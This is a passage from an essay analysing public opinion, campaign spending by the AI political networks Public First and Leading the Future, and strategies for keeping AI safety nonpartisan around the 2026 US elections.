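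Jobs are a separate worry. McClain and Park found that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Fewer people fear for their own jobs, and that fear is more partisan. In Annenberg's February–March survey, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

Many people worry about catastrophe but disagree about what to give up to prevent it. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping the lead. If AI becomes partisan, the parties may well divide over China rather than over whether the danger exists.

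Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, found that people supported six AI safety measures, including a kill switch and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. A campaigner could therefore build a coalition without first persuading everyone that extinction is possible, but support for a kill switch doesn't show that voters share her reasons.

The data centre campaign also partly tests the fear that campaigning will polarise voters. Democrats made opposition to data centres one of their themes, and by the election most opponents of data centres were voting Democratic, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But opposition also grew among Republicans. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share opposing local data centres rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats.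 Some Republican politicians followed their voters in opposing data centres. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, but said during his unsuccessful campaign that it would stop issuing permits for data centres.

This counts against the idea that voters automatically reject whatever the other party supports, but it may not apply to catastrophic risk. People can form their own opinions about data centres because they can see the buildings and read their own electricity bills. They may rely more on their party when judging the risk of losing control of AI, which they can't observe in advance.

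The result also does not show that the issue of data centres won the election for Democrats. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after adjustment for party, ideology and demographic differences. But some people may have chosen the candidate first and then adopted the candidate's view of data centres, as Cohen's students did with welfare.

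### Concern is not salience

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and it determines whether they will change their votes over it. McGuire observed earlier in 2026 that AI did not appear on Gallup's list of the country's most important issues. A poll of Wisconsin voters before the midterms found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

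The NBC figure of 56% is consistent with this because it measures something different. Voters who would never have mentioned data centres may still call them a major factor when a pollster names them, and they can call several other issues major factors too.

Low salience can make a popular law politically weak. If 80% of voters favour the law but only 1% of them would change their vote over it, a politician gains 0.8% of the electorate by supporting it. If another 10% oppose the law and a tenth of them would change their vote over it, the politician loses 1%. A small, determined lobby defeats a large, mildly interested majority in roughly this way.

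If campaigners make voters care more about AI risk, the parties have more reason to compete over it. They can try to outbid each other, as some candidates did on data centres, or take opposite sides. So far AI regulation looks less divided than most subjects. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas, "about the same" was a more common answer for AI regulation than for any other area, though only 24% of respondents gave it.

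### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI in the 2026 elections, and both backed Democrats and Republicans. Public First supports stricter oversight. About half the money raised by its fundraising arm, Public First Action, came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026). Leading the Future favors lighter rules. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

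Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won, with two races still undecided, according to a count NDTV Profit published shortly after the election. These success rates, 59% and 85%, are very weak evidence of which network had more influence.

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. If each of the 48 had an 85% chance of winning without the group's money, about 41 would have won anyway and the spending would have added no wins. If each of Public First's 17 candidates had a 40% chance without its money, about seven would have won anyway, and the spending could account for three more wins. These starting chances are invented, but calculating the effect of the spending requires some estimate of them.

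Many of the decisive contests also took place months earlier. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) found that the two networks fought each other in several primaries, then largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections. That was probably a sensible use of money. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom people chose in general elections. They found more evidence of an effect in primaries, where voters can't simply follow a party label.

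The most expensive of these fights was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. A group funded mostly by Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost in June.

The race counts as one defeat for Public First and a great success for Leading the Future. Bores lost even though his side spent nearly twice as much, so money alone doesn't explain the result, and nobody knows whether he would have won if both networks had stayed away. His loss could have frightened other legislators out of writing AI laws, which would be a large effect that win rates don't measure. It also provoked a reaction against Leading the Future. Brockman dropped plans to give the group another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and the investor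 Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

A winning candidate may not do what the donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. But a network that wants Congress to do nothing needs fewer supporters there than one that wants a law. It can succeed by persuading a few senators to block or weaken a bill, so even modest access to members in safe seats may be worth paying for.

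### Campaigning without choosing a party

People who accept the danger of polarisation can still support cautious candidates in both parties' primaries, as Herd proposes for the presidency. This avoids taking sides in the general election, and because the candidates in a primary belong to the same party, none of them can use the issue of AI to attack the other party. Public First fits this approach, since two former congressmen run it together, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart.

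However, campaigning equally hard to both parties' voters may not persuade them equally. If Democratic voters are more receptive, candidates who are cautious about AI will win more Democratic primaries, and the parties will still diverge on the issue. Some people therefore recommend putting more work into persuading conservatives, even where it is harder.

Others have proposed a new centrist party that would spend perhaps 10 to 25% of its time on AI. One supporter estimated that winning 5% of the presidential vote might cost about $20 million, or $90 million at worst. The lower figure seems optimistic, because it comes from the Green Party's 2024 campaign, and the Greens already had loyal voters and an organisation. A new party could also help the major party it liked less. For example, if it took three points from the major party closer to its views and one from the other, the margin would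 shift two points towards the other.

A small party can still bargain for influence. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. polled at around 5% as an independent in 2024, endorsed Trump and became health secretary. But he gained that influence by joining one side, which people who fear polarisation want to avoid.

The quietest option is to work with officials of whichever party holds office. This doesn't signal to voters that the issue belongs to one party. It suits technical measures such as better security for models, but is much less suited to a law that powerful companies oppose. Amy McKay, a political scientist, estimated that it takes about 3.5 lobbyists in favour of a proposal to offset one against it. Officials under that pressure may need to know that voters care about the issue, and quiet work does nothing to raise public concern.

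### The cost of silence

If one party really is much more dangerous, people who know a lot about AI would be withholding a relevant judgement from voters by using any of these methods, and that party might win because of it. The volunteers for Harris took this view when they decided to campaign openly in 2024.

Donations of $10 million would lower the risk of catastrophe by an estimated 0.004 percentage points. Suppose that a law with support from both parties would lower that risk by one percentage point. The donations would then do more harm than good if they reduced the law's chance of passing by more than roughly 0.4 percentage points.

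That is a small number, which seems to favour caution. But one set of donations probably does little to polarise a national issue, since presidents, party leaders and large companies have far more influence over each party's views. The risk is greater when the best-known researchers and organisations all endorse the same candidate, because the whole field then becomes associated with one party. Staying silent also won't keep the issue nonpartisan if the parties are going to divide over AI anyway.

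Campaigners can reduce the conflict by criticising decisions instead of parties. A campaigner could criticise both Trump's approval of chip sales to China and Newsom's veto of SB 1047, and give each man credit if he changed course. Voters would learn what each politician had done, and both parties would still have a reason to compete for the campaigner's approval. This approach makes sense for someone who thinks the parties differ only moderately, or who isn't sure which is safer. It will not satisfy someone who is confident that the next president will make the irreversible decisions and that one candidate would make them disastrously, because a reputation for fairness would be of little use after the election.
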